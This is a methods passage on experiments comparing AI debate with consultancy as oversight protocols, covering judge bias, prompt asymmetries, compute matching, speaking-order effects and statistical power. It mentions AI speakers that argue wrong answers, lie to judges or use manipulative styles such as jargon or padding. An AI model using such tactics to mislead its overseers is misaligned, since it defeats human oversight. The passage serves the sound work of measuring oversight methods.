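An experimenter can detect this kind of dependence by reusing the transcripts with a second judge and a second prompt, which takes much less computation than running new debates. To keep the prompts from favouring one condition, the experimenter should try the same number of versions for each condition on a separate set of questions, then settle on the final prompts before the main test.

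### A judge who agrees too easily

In the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, the untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge sided with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. This bias lowers accuracy in single consultancy but does much less harm in debate, where a judge that tends to agree with whatever it reads still has to choose between two sides. If the experimenter doesn't correct the bias, some of debate's measured advantage over single consultancy will come from avoiding it.

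A judge biased toward accepting answers accepts most right answers but also many wrong ones. An experimenter can reveal this bias by reporting the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) found this pattern in language models that grade other models' answers, and having several of them vote was not enough to correct it.

Approval rates are also a poor substitute for known answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If a share θ of the answers is right, the judge approves

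0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ) = 0.3 + 0.6θ

of them. A real improvement from 50% to 90% would look like an improvement from 60% to 84%.

Arnesen and colleagues tried to remove the bias by fine-tuning the judge on 851 debate transcripts and 760 consultancy transcripts from the two earlier studies with human judges. They trained it to predict which side the human judge had favoured and how confidently. To measure the trained judge's confidence, they used the probability it assigned to each speaker's name, which matched the true success rate better than the percentage it wrote. On held-out transcripts, fine-tuning made the judge more accurate and better calibrated in both formats.

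The near-equal numbers of transcripts reduce the risk that the judge does better on one format merely because it had more training on it. But the quality of the labels probably differed between formats. Arnesen and colleagues estimate that roughly 10% of the human verdicts were wrong. In the two source studies, people misjudged 12–16% of the main debates and 22–26% of the consultancies. If the training sample had a similar imbalance, the judge was trained on less accurate labels for consultancy. For one group of consultancies, it was also trained to predict the human's verdict after the third round from the first round alone.

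The training data contained no double consultancies either. The judge had learned from debates in which speakers answer each other, and then had to assess pairs of speakers who had never seen each other's work. The judge's unfamiliarity with such transcripts could explain some of debate's two-point lead over double consultancy.

To test for this, an experimenter could train one judge only on debates and another only on consultancies, then have each judge both formats. If each judge does better on its own format, familiarity is part of the measured effect. Scoring the same transcripts with an untrained judge is another check, and it takes less work. To prevent the problem, the training set should include every format in the experiment, with labels of similar accuracy.

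### Warnings that only some judges received

The judges in the Arnesen study also received different instructions in debate and in consultancy.

| Instruction to the judge | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer is correct | Yes | Yes |
| The software marks genuine and invalid quotations | Yes | Yes |
| The speaker defends the wrong answer half the time | No | Yes |
| The speaker may lie, so trust only genuine quotations | No | Yes |
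| Suspect the answer if better arguments for it seem to be missing | No | Yes |

Some of these differences are unavoidable. A debate judge already knows that exactly one speaker is defending the wrong answer, and someone who hears only one side has more reason to think about what is missing. But the warning to trust only quotations could appear in both conditions, because it applies just as well to debaters. Including it only in consultancy could help consultancy by protecting the judge from false claims, or hurt it by making the judge ignore sound reasoning.

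This difference probably also affects the middle of the sequence. In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads each side with the consultancy prompt. In double consultancy, the judge makes a single choice between two named speakers, which fits the debate prompt. If Arnesen and colleagues used that prompt, the three-point gain from ensembled to double consultancy includes the effects of both dropping the warnings and comparing the two sides.

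Experimenters can fix this by putting every instruction that makes sense in both conditions into both prompts. They can test any other instruction by running each condition with and without it. If the quotation warning had made no difference in either format, a reader could disregard it.

### Matching computation

Debate usually takes more computation than consultancy, and extra computation can improve results by itself. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) studies another kind of debate, in which several models discuss a question and then settle on an answer without a judge. Three small models debating for three rounds beat a single model by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three tests, but they produced nine responses and the single model produced one. A majority vote over nine independent responses did about as well as debate on two of the tests and 2.3 points better on the third.

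*Think More or Read More?* (2026) matched the number of tokens instead. Voting over independent answers equalled or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings. These studies show that an advantage over a single attempt may come from using more computation. They don't show that debate fails as a form of oversight, because they measure whether models can find the right answer, whereas models under oversight might agree on a lie.

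Matching the number of samples (the separate drafts a model writes), speeches or tokens gives different comparisons. If every speaker writes four drafts of a speech and submits the best, a debate uses eight drafts per round and a consultancy uses four. Giving the consultant eight drafts equalises the total, but also means the consultant chooses the speech from twice as many drafts as either debater has. Giving the consultant twice as many speeches equalises how much the judge reads, but the extra speeches may only repeat the earlier ones. A token count can include everyone's private reasoning, but it doesn't distinguish longer thinking by the judge from longer thinking by a speaker.

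The number of rounds also affects the comparison. Khan and colleagues found that more rounds helped consultancy but not debate, so debate would look better relative to consultancy after one round than after three.

The published token estimates, which exclude the tokens used to write the initial answer, allow a simple check of the 2026 results. The scores below are for the larger Qwen pairing with the original judge and prompt.

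| Condition | What the judge reads besides the answer | Tokens per problem | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openings-only consultancy | Nothing | 21,100 | 0.661 |
| Openings-only debate | The critic's opening | 30,600 | 0.846 |
| Consultancy | Two rounds of defence | 38,000 | 0.692 |
| Debate | The critic's opening and two rounds from both speakers | 60,300 | 0.833 |

Openings-only debate used about 19% fewer tokens than full consultancy and scored 15 points higher. On the two logic pairings, it used 27% and 36% fewer tokens, and the judge's error rate was about ten percentage points lower. These token counts are approximate, but extra computation is a poor explanation for the critic's benefit if the condition with the critic used fewer tokens.

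Elasky and colleagues also tested whether extra computation explains debate's advantage by adding a second consultant, which produced and defended its own answer. This raised macro-F1 by 2.1 points on the larger Qwen pairing (p = 0.24) and lowered it by 5.6 points on the smaller one (p = 0.003). They concluded that more one-sided argument does not replace a critic. The larger pairing is the relevant test, because debate had no advantage on the smaller one.

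However, the test is less strict than it looks, because the second consultant brought a second answer and the judge had to rule on both. Computation per problem doubled, but computation per verdict stayed about the same. A closer match would use the extra tokens on the original answer, for example by having the judge assess the same consultancy several times and take a vote.

Elasky and colleagues called this condition double consultancy. In the Arnesen version, exactly one of the two answers is right, but here both can be right or both wrong. Evidence for one answer therefore gives the judge no firm reason to reject the other, which removes most of the benefit of comparing opposed cases.

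Jiang and colleagues used the same name for a third design. In it, two different models that had already disagreed each wrote five turns of argument without seeing the other's, and the judge read both sets in random order. Judges averaged 57.0% accuracy with this format and 49.2% with debate across all tests.

### Length and speaking order

Even when computation is equal, the form of the speeches can sway the judge. Khan and colleagues found that language-model judges favoured longer arguments even when these were of lower quality. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested human judges with AI-written debates about detective stories. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches in one of four manipulative styles, such as heavy jargon or greater length. Across all four styles, judges shifted towards the rewritten side by 8.6 points.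 The estimate for longer speeches was 11.1 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 22.3. Those speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so an experimenter who wanted to isolate length would have to add words without adding reasons.

Speaking order may matter more. In that study, the 369 judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. If a gap that large were typical, letting the right side speak first in 60% of debates would raise accuracy by 2.2 points compared with an even split. That is as large as debate's lead over double consultancy in the Arnesen experiment.

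The effect of speaking order is uncertain because Liu and colleagues used only four stories and kept the order fixed within each. The correct side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the 22-point gap could partly come from two stories being easier. Running every story in both orders would separate the effect of order from differences between the stories.

Arnesen and colleagues randomised the order in which the judge saw the speakers. With 433 questions, chance imbalances would usually be small, but with 50 they could easily shift accuracy by a point or two if order mattered as much as in the detective debates. It is more precise to have a model judge every transcript in both orders and average the results. The share of verdicts that change with the order also measures the bias. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), reversing two answers changed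 32% of the weakest judge's verdicts and 14.7% of those from one of the strongest.

The experimenter can only swap the text when both sides write at the same time. If the second speaker has read the first speaker's text, the experimenter has to run the debate again with the roles reversed. The experimenter also needs to swap the speakers' names separately from their positions, because *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that both label wording and speech order influenced model judges.

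Order bias can also distort the measured difference between conditions. In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads one side at a time, so neither side comes first. Double consultancy and debate are both exposed to order bias, so comparing them with ensembled consultancy could understate the benefit of seeing the two sides together.

### The same answers and the same questions

When a model writes its own answer, a second run may turn a wrong answer into a right one. If consultancy and debate each start with a new answer, the judge faces a different task in each. Elasky and colleagues avoided this by saving each initial answer and reusing it across formats, except in the Gemini consultancy run, where the answers did not always match those in the other formats. Part of the 14-point lead on that pairing may therefore come from the different answers.

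A proposer who expects a critic might write a more careful solution, and reusing fixed answers excludes that benefit. Fixed answers are right for measuring how a critic affects the judge, but measuring the whole protocol requires new answers, with the proposer's accuracy reported alongside the judge's.

Missing questions can also create a difference between conditions, especially since debate involves more model calls and so has more chances to fail. Suppose a judge is 80% accurate on most questions but only 50% accurate on the hardest 5%, where speeches tend to exceed the length limit. The judge's true accuracy is 78.5%, but the measured accuracy is 80% if the experimenter drops the hardest questions. If those questions fail only in debate, debate's score rises by 1.5 points even though the judge is no more accurate.

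Elasky and colleagues excluded fewer than 5% of questions and compared formats only on questions completed in every format. Some of their supplementary error rates don't follow this rule. For the smaller Qwen pairing, the consultancy figures cover 1,138 problems, while those for the other formats cover about 988. They state that the difference doesn't affect the rates, but it could if the roughly 150 additional problems are easier or harder than the rest.

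With human judges, the experimenter also has to consider who is excluded. Liu and colleagues excluded 31 of 400 people for failing a question about the story or reading too fast. People answered the story question after giving their verdict, so a confusing debate could have caused some of the failures. Comparing the number of exclusions in each condition, and repeating the analysis with everyone included, would show whether the exclusions affected the results.

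### What to disclose

A report that compares oversight protocols should include:

- the exact judge model, any data and labels used to train it, and results with at least one other judge;
- the full prompts for speakers and judges in every condition, and how many versions the researchers tried for each;
- the judge's acceptance rate for right answers and its rejection rate for wrong ones;
- the drafts, speeches and tokens behind each verdict, including private reasoning where the provider reveals it;
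- how the researchers assigned speaking order and names, and how often swapping them changes a verdict;
- which answers and speeches the conditions share;
- how many questions, judges and unreadable verdicts each condition lost, and why.

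## How many questions and judges the comparison needs

Finding out which part of debate helps takes far more data than finding out whether debate helps. In Arnesen and colleagues' sequence, debate beat single consultancy by nine points, but the last step, from double consultancy to debate, added only two of those points. The number of questions a study needs grows with the inverse square of the difference it has to detect, so a two-point step takes about (9 ÷ 2)², or 20, times as many questions as a nine-point gap.

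### The two-point step on 433 questions

The standard error of a measured accuracy is the typical size of its random error. If two conditions use separate sets of n questions and have accuracies p₁ and p₂, the standard error of their difference is

SE = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ n]

A difference usually counts as statistically significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time when there is no true difference. Power is the probability that a study gets a significant result when a true difference of a given size exists. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that the study would find with a chosen power, usually 80%:

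minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE

For accuracies of 75% and 77% on 433 questions each, the standard error of the difference is 2.9 points and the minimum detectable effect is about 8 points.

Using the same questions in both conditions helps, because a question that is easy in one is usually easy in the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends subtracting the two scores question by question and calculating the standard error from those differences. With right-or-wrong verdicts, the result depends on d, the share of questions on which only one of the two conditions produces a correct verdict. If δ is the difference in accuracy, then

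paired SE = √[(d − δ²) ÷ n]

n = 2.8² × (d − δ²) ÷ δ²

If d is 20%, with 11% of the questions judged correctly only in debate and 9% only in double consultancy, the standard error falls to 2.1 points and the minimum detectable effect to 6 points. Detecting a two-point effect would take about 3,900 questions. If d were the same for every contrast, the whole sequence would need the following numbers.

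| Contrast | Difference | Questions needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy to debate | 9 points | 190 |
| Single to ensembled consultancy | 4 points | 970 |
| Ensembled to double consultancy | 3 points | 1,700 |
| Double consultancy to debate | 2 points | 3,900 |

These figures are illustrative, because the 20% is an assumption and the published accuracies pool several checkpoints. Still, they show that 433 questions are plenty for the total effect but too few for any single step. Even all of the about 3,400 questions in the HARD half of QuALITY would be too few for the last step.

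A significant result from a study this small can also be misleading. If the true effect is two points, 433 questions give a significant result only about 15% of the time. An estimate must be at least 4.2 points to be significant, so any significant result in the right direction would be more than twice the true effect.

### More runs, checkpoints and temperature

Running each question several times reduces the part of the noise that comes from chance in the speeches and verdicts. Miller's sample-size formula separates the two parts:

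n = 2.8² × (ω² + σ_A² ÷ K_A + σ_B² ÷ K_B) ÷ δ²

Here ω² is how much the true difference between conditions A and B varies from question to question. The σ² terms are the run-to-run variances within each condition, and the K terms are the numbers of runs per question. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, increasing the runs per question from one to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

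If half of the variance in the two-point example came from run-to-run chance, four runs per condition would reduce the number of questions needed from 3,900 to about 2,450. More runs could not reduce it below about 1,960. A run means a new debate with new speeches, since a second verdict on the same transcript averages out only the judge's randomness.

Experimenters can measure this chance variation by running one condition twice and comparing the two runs, since any difference must be noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a null test. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper about software for comparing evaluations, two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

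Setting a model's temperature to zero, which makes its output nearly deterministic, does not replace more runs. A judge that would be right 60% of the time on one question and 40% on another becomes always right on the first and always wrong on the second. In an example Miller works through, this effect triples the variance that repeating each question cannot remove.

Testing several checkpoints of one model is like repeating a run, because it adds verdicts without adding questions. Five checkpoints tested on 433 questions give 2,165 verdicts in each condition. Treating these verdicts as independent would give a standard error of about 1.0 point for the debate step. If half of the single-run variance comes from differences between questions, the standard error is about 1.7 points, before accounting for anything else the checkpoints share.

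This matters for the main training result in the same paper, where Arnesen and colleagues report that judge accuracy rose four points between the imitation-trained debater and the fully trained one, with p < 10⁻⁶. Four per cent of 433 questions is about 17. With one verdict per question for each debater, p would be about 10⁻⁵ even if those 17 verdicts changed from wrong to right and no others changed. The reported value must therefore be based on more verdicts, and its strength as evidence depends on whether the calculation treated them as independent.

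### Interactions need four times as much data

The earlier sections recommended crossing replies with training in a two-by-two design. Let A and B be the accuracies without and with replies for speakers trained alone, and C and D the same for speakers trained against an opponent. Then

main effect of replies = ½(B − A) + ½(D − C)

interaction = (D − C) − (B − A)

If each accuracy has a standard error of s and the errors are independent, the main effect has a variance of 4 × (½)² × s² = s² and the interaction has a variance of 4s². The interaction's standard error is therefore 2s, twice that of the main effect. Using the same questions in all four conditions reduces both standard errors, but their ratio stays the same if all pairs of conditions are equally correlated. Detecting an interaction as large as the main effect takes four times as much data, and detecting an interaction half that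 size takes sixteen times as much.

In the invented example from earlier, training had a main effect of six points and the interaction was eight points. With 433 separate questions in each condition, the standard error would be 2.2 points for the main effect and 4.3 points for the interaction. The study would have about 80% power to detect the six-point main effect, but would need about 990 questions per condition for the same power to detect the eight-point interaction.

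The claim that replies and training matter more on hard questions is also a claim about an interaction. In the Arnesen experiment, debate led double consultancy by 3.7 points on the roughly 147 hard questions and by 0.3 points on the 286 easy ones. The difference between these leads is 3.4 points, with a 95% interval of about −5.5 to 12.3 if d is again 20%. The data barely support the pattern, but it is worth following up.

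Carro and colleagues planned their human study to detect an interaction between the protocol and whether judges began with a correct general belief. They calculated that they needed at least 200 people across ten groups to detect a "medium" effect with 80% power. That label is misleading for right-or-wrong answers, because with accuracy near 50%, it means that the gap between the two kinds of judge would vary across protocols with a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points. Their final sample of 507 people is still small for detecting subtler effects.

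### Stories, judges and training runs

Questions about the same story are not fully independent, since a speaker who misreads the story may lose on all of them. Miller compared ordinary standard errors with ones that account for such groups, and found that the correct figure was 3.05 times as large on one reading test and 1.10 times as large on another. The calculation first adds up each story's deviations from the average difference, then treats the stories as the independent units:

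clustered SE = (1 ÷ n) × √[Σ over stories (Σ within story (x − x̄))²]

Here x is the difference between the two conditions on one question and x̄ is its average. A common approximation for planning multiplies the required number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per story and ρ is the correlation between the values of x for questions about the same story. With five questions per story and a correlation of 0.1, the two-point step would need about 5,500 questions instead of 3,900.

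The same applies to people who judge more than one question. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* had 896 sessions but only 68 judges, so one gullible person could affect about 13 results. Using each judge in both conditions cancels out general differences in skill, though not differences in how people respond to debate. Carro and colleagues gave each person a single debate or consultancy, which avoids the problem but requires many more people.

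Some of Carro and colleagues' judges also discussed a debate in small groups before answering again. To test whether accuracy changed, the researchers added up the net change in correct answers in each room, then repeatedly reversed the sign of randomly chosen rooms' totals to see how large a change chance could produce. This treats each room as one observation.

Variation between training runs is a harder problem. Suppose judge accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across debaters trained with identical settings but different random seeds, and varies equally across consultants. With one trained model of each kind, the difference in judge accuracy has a standard error of at least 1.5 × √2 = 2.1 points, even with unlimited questions. Detecting a two-point effect of training would take at least nine runs of each kind. A p-value from one debater and one consultant therefore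 applies only to those two models.

In 2026, Kenton and colleagues compared three RLAIF runs with four debate runs and found a 2.1-point difference in peak accuracy. With so few runs, this difference would be significant only if the standard deviation between runs were about one point or less.

Results also vary with the choice of judge and prompt, and adding questions does not reduce this variation. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ordinary standard errors were 53–70% too small in two applications because they omitted this variation. More data made the problem worse, because the confidence interval narrowed around a value that depended on one particular setup.

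In the programming experiment by Elasky and colleagues, for example, debate led consultancy by 14 points, with a 95% interval of 10.5 to 17.8 points. With a different judge or prompt, the leads ranged from 1.9 to 7.3 points, all well below that interval.

### Comparing debate and consultancy with human judges

The human results from Carro and colleagues show why the two protocols need a direct comparison. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate (p = 0.028), and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 who talked to a consultant (p = 1.0). The paper says that debate improves accuracy "whereas consultancy does not".

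Each of those p-values comes from a test of whether one group changed, not whether the groups changed by different amounts. Suppose one protocol improves accuracy by 10 points and another by 8, each with a standard error of 4.5. The first gain is significant and the second isn't, but the difference between them is 2 points with a standard error of 6.4.

In the published counts, 53 of the 92 judges were right after the debate, compared with 39 of the 80 after the consultancy. In the debate group, 19 judges switched from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. In the consultancy group, 16 switched from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. The following table gives three comparisons calculated from these numbers, without correction for multiple tests.

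| Measure | Debate | Consultancy | Difference in points | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 57.6% | 48.8% | 8.9 | −6 to 24 | 0.24 |
| Change in accuracy | +16.3 | −2.5 | 18.8 | 2 to 36 | 0.03 |
| Final accuracy if half of each group had started out right | 62.3% | 48.6% | 13.8 | 0 to 27 | 0.045 |

The first two rows differ because the debate group started ten points lower. Comparing final accuracy ignores this gap, which may hide some of debate's benefit. Comparing changes may exaggerate the benefit, since a group that starts at 41% has more wrong answers to correct. The last row is probably the fairest comparison because it applies each group's rates of correction and error to the same starting point. It also has the smallest standard error. Subtracting the first answer from the last adds noise when the two are only weakly related, as they were in the consultancy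 group.

The two protocols differed most clearly in how often judges abandoned a right answer. Debate misled 4 of the 38 judges who started out right (11%), while consultancy misled 18 of 41 (44%; p ≈ 0.001). The protocols corrected similar shares of the judges who started out wrong, 35% for debate and 41% for consultancy. So debate's advantage here may come more from protecting judges from a misleading speaker than from correcting their mistakes. The earlier study of controversial claims had a similar pattern among judges with mainstream views. But picking the largest difference after seeing the results makes a small p-value more likely, so a new study should choose this comparison in advance.

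The data favour debate but are not conclusive. The 172 judges shared ten topics. If answers within a topic had a correlation of 0.04, the most that Carro and colleagues found among AI judges, the p-value for the difference in change between debate and consultancy would rise from 0.03 to about 0.06. The two conditions may also have attracted different people, since average pay was £16.93 an hour for debate and £11.48 for consultancy, and the researchers adjusted pay during the study.

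With groups of this size, the minimum detectable difference in final accuracy is about 21 points. A study would need roughly 490 people per protocol to detect the observed 8.9-point difference with 80% power. Testing for a two-point difference would take more than 7,000 people per condition if each person judged one question, so human studies are better suited to large differences.

### Mixed results with AI judges

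Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI judges. The next table shows accuracy for models that received no instructions about what to believe. The p-values include a correction for multiple tests.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
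| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |
| Gemma-3-4b | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

Claude Sonnet 4's results show how the mistake described above can happen. Its accuracy fell by 7.8 points after consultancy (p = 0.041) and by 6.3 points after debate (p = 0.068). These falls differ by only 1.5 points, and a direct comparison of final accuracy gave a corrected p-value of 1.0. A reader who looked only at which fall was significant could still conclude that consultancy harmed this judge and debate did not.

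The one significant improvement in the table also rests on few changed verdicts. Debate corrected 13 of GPT-5.2's 198 verdicts and made 2 correct ones wrong. The 198 verdicts came from about 99 pairs of claims, each judged once with the right side first and once with it second. If every change had happened in both orders, debate would have corrected the verdicts on about seven pairs and made them wrong on one, giving a p-value of about 0.07 even before correcting for multiple comparisons. Carro and colleagues found very little correlation between verdicts on the same topic, but two verdicts on the same pair of claims could be more closely related.

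Speaking order strongly affected the smaller models' accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B was right after 83.3% of debates when the argument for the right answer came first and 42.4% when it came second. Its average drop of about 12 points therefore combines a 9-point gain in the first order with a 32-point loss in the second. An experiment that used only one order would have found only the gain or only the loss, and a larger sample would have made the wrong conclusion look more certain.

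Results changed again when the researchers instructed judges to hold a correct or mistaken general belief. Debate raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.8% to 60.9% (p = 0.022) and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1% (p < 0.001), but made little difference to GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash. The human gain was 6.5 points larger than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but the 95% interval was about −4 to 17, so these data don't show that people benefit more from debate than every AI judge does. Many of the uninstructed models also started out too accurate to improve much.

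Adding more judges to each debate does not reliably give a clearer result. In the same study, increasing panels of AI judges from three to seven had no significant effect on final accuracy. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so seven copies provide much less information than seven independent judges. Having a panel vote also changes the protocol, because the experiment then measures the panel's accuracy instead of a single judge's.

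### Correcting for several tests

Comparing a sequence of conditions usually involves several tests, and each adds a chance of a false positive. With 30 independent tests of effects that do not exist, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 79%. Holm's method limits this risk by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first adjusted value above 0.05.

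The correction can substantially raise p-values and the number of questions needed. For the debate group in the human study, an exact test on the 23 people who changed their minds gives p = 0.003, which the study's correction for its other tests raised to 0.028. For 80% power to detect the two-point step after the strictest correction for three steps, an experimenter would need about 5,200 questions instead of 3,900.

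Deciding which tests to correct together is partly a matter of judgement. Elasky and colleagues made about 30 comparisons and divided them into families. Debate's lead over consultancy remains significant on three pairings after Holm's correction across the five main tests. The lead on the Opus pairing had p = 0.003, which would no longer be significant if multiplied by 30, although that correction would be harsh for comparisons that share much of their data. Naming one or two main contrasts before the experiment avoids most of the argument over how to group the tests.

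*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) bases its advice for small evaluations on simulations. It recommends intervals for paired differences, corrected for the number of comparisons, over checking by eye whether error bars overlap. It advises against bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the data, when there are fewer than 100 items. The accompanying software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

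Arawjo warns most strongly against running statistical tests directly on an AI judge's scores, even if the judge usually agrees with people. In an oversight experiment, this warning applies when a model rates the transcripts, but not to judge accuracy, because the correct answers are known and the judge's mistakes are what the researchers want to measure. Elasky and colleagues used a model's ratings of transcripts to estimate how often judges checked a critic's claims. Their intervals, about ±10 to 13 points for each rate, account for the choice of transcripts but not for the rating model's errors. Arawjo recommends having people label a sample and using those labels to correct the AI ratings.

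### Showing that a feature adds nothing

A study can be too small to detect a real effect, so a non-significant result doesn't show that a feature has no effect. Arnesen and colleagues describe judges as equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates. With 433 questions and the same assumptions as before, the 95% interval around a difference of zero would be about ±4 points, so the study could have missed an effect twice as large as the difference in accuracy between double consultancy and debate.

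Elasky and colleagues handled this better for the two pairings on which debate had no detectable advantage. They state that the results are "not formally equivalent to zero", give the minimum detectable effects of 3.3 and 4.6 points of macro-F1, and interpret the results as showing no gain larger than about 3 to 5 points. Other researchers could copy this statement almost word for word. The confidence intervals are also worth reporting, because they show which effects fit the data collected, not just the size of effect the study could usually detect. The upper ends of those intervals were 3.7 and 3.1 points.

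In an equivalence test, the experimenter chooses a margin before collecting data, which is the largest difference too small to matter. The result supports equivalence if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between minus and plus that margin. Given the reported standard errors, both of these pairings would pass with a margin of 5 points and fail with a margin of 2, so an experimenter who chose the margin afterwards could get either answer.

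Showing that two conditions are equivalent within two points would take about 4,300 questions if they disagreed on 20% of them and truly had equal accuracy. Some ablations produce less disagreement. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches, the judge read the same answers and openings as before, and only 3.7% of verdicts changed on the larger Qwen pairing. At that rate, about 800 questions would be enough for a two-point margin and about 3,200 for a one-point margin. Experimenters can reduce disagreement in the same way in the step from ensembled to double consultancy by giving the judge exactly the same speeches in both conditions. They can't do this for debate and double consultancy, because the speakers write different speeches, so that step will still need the most questions.
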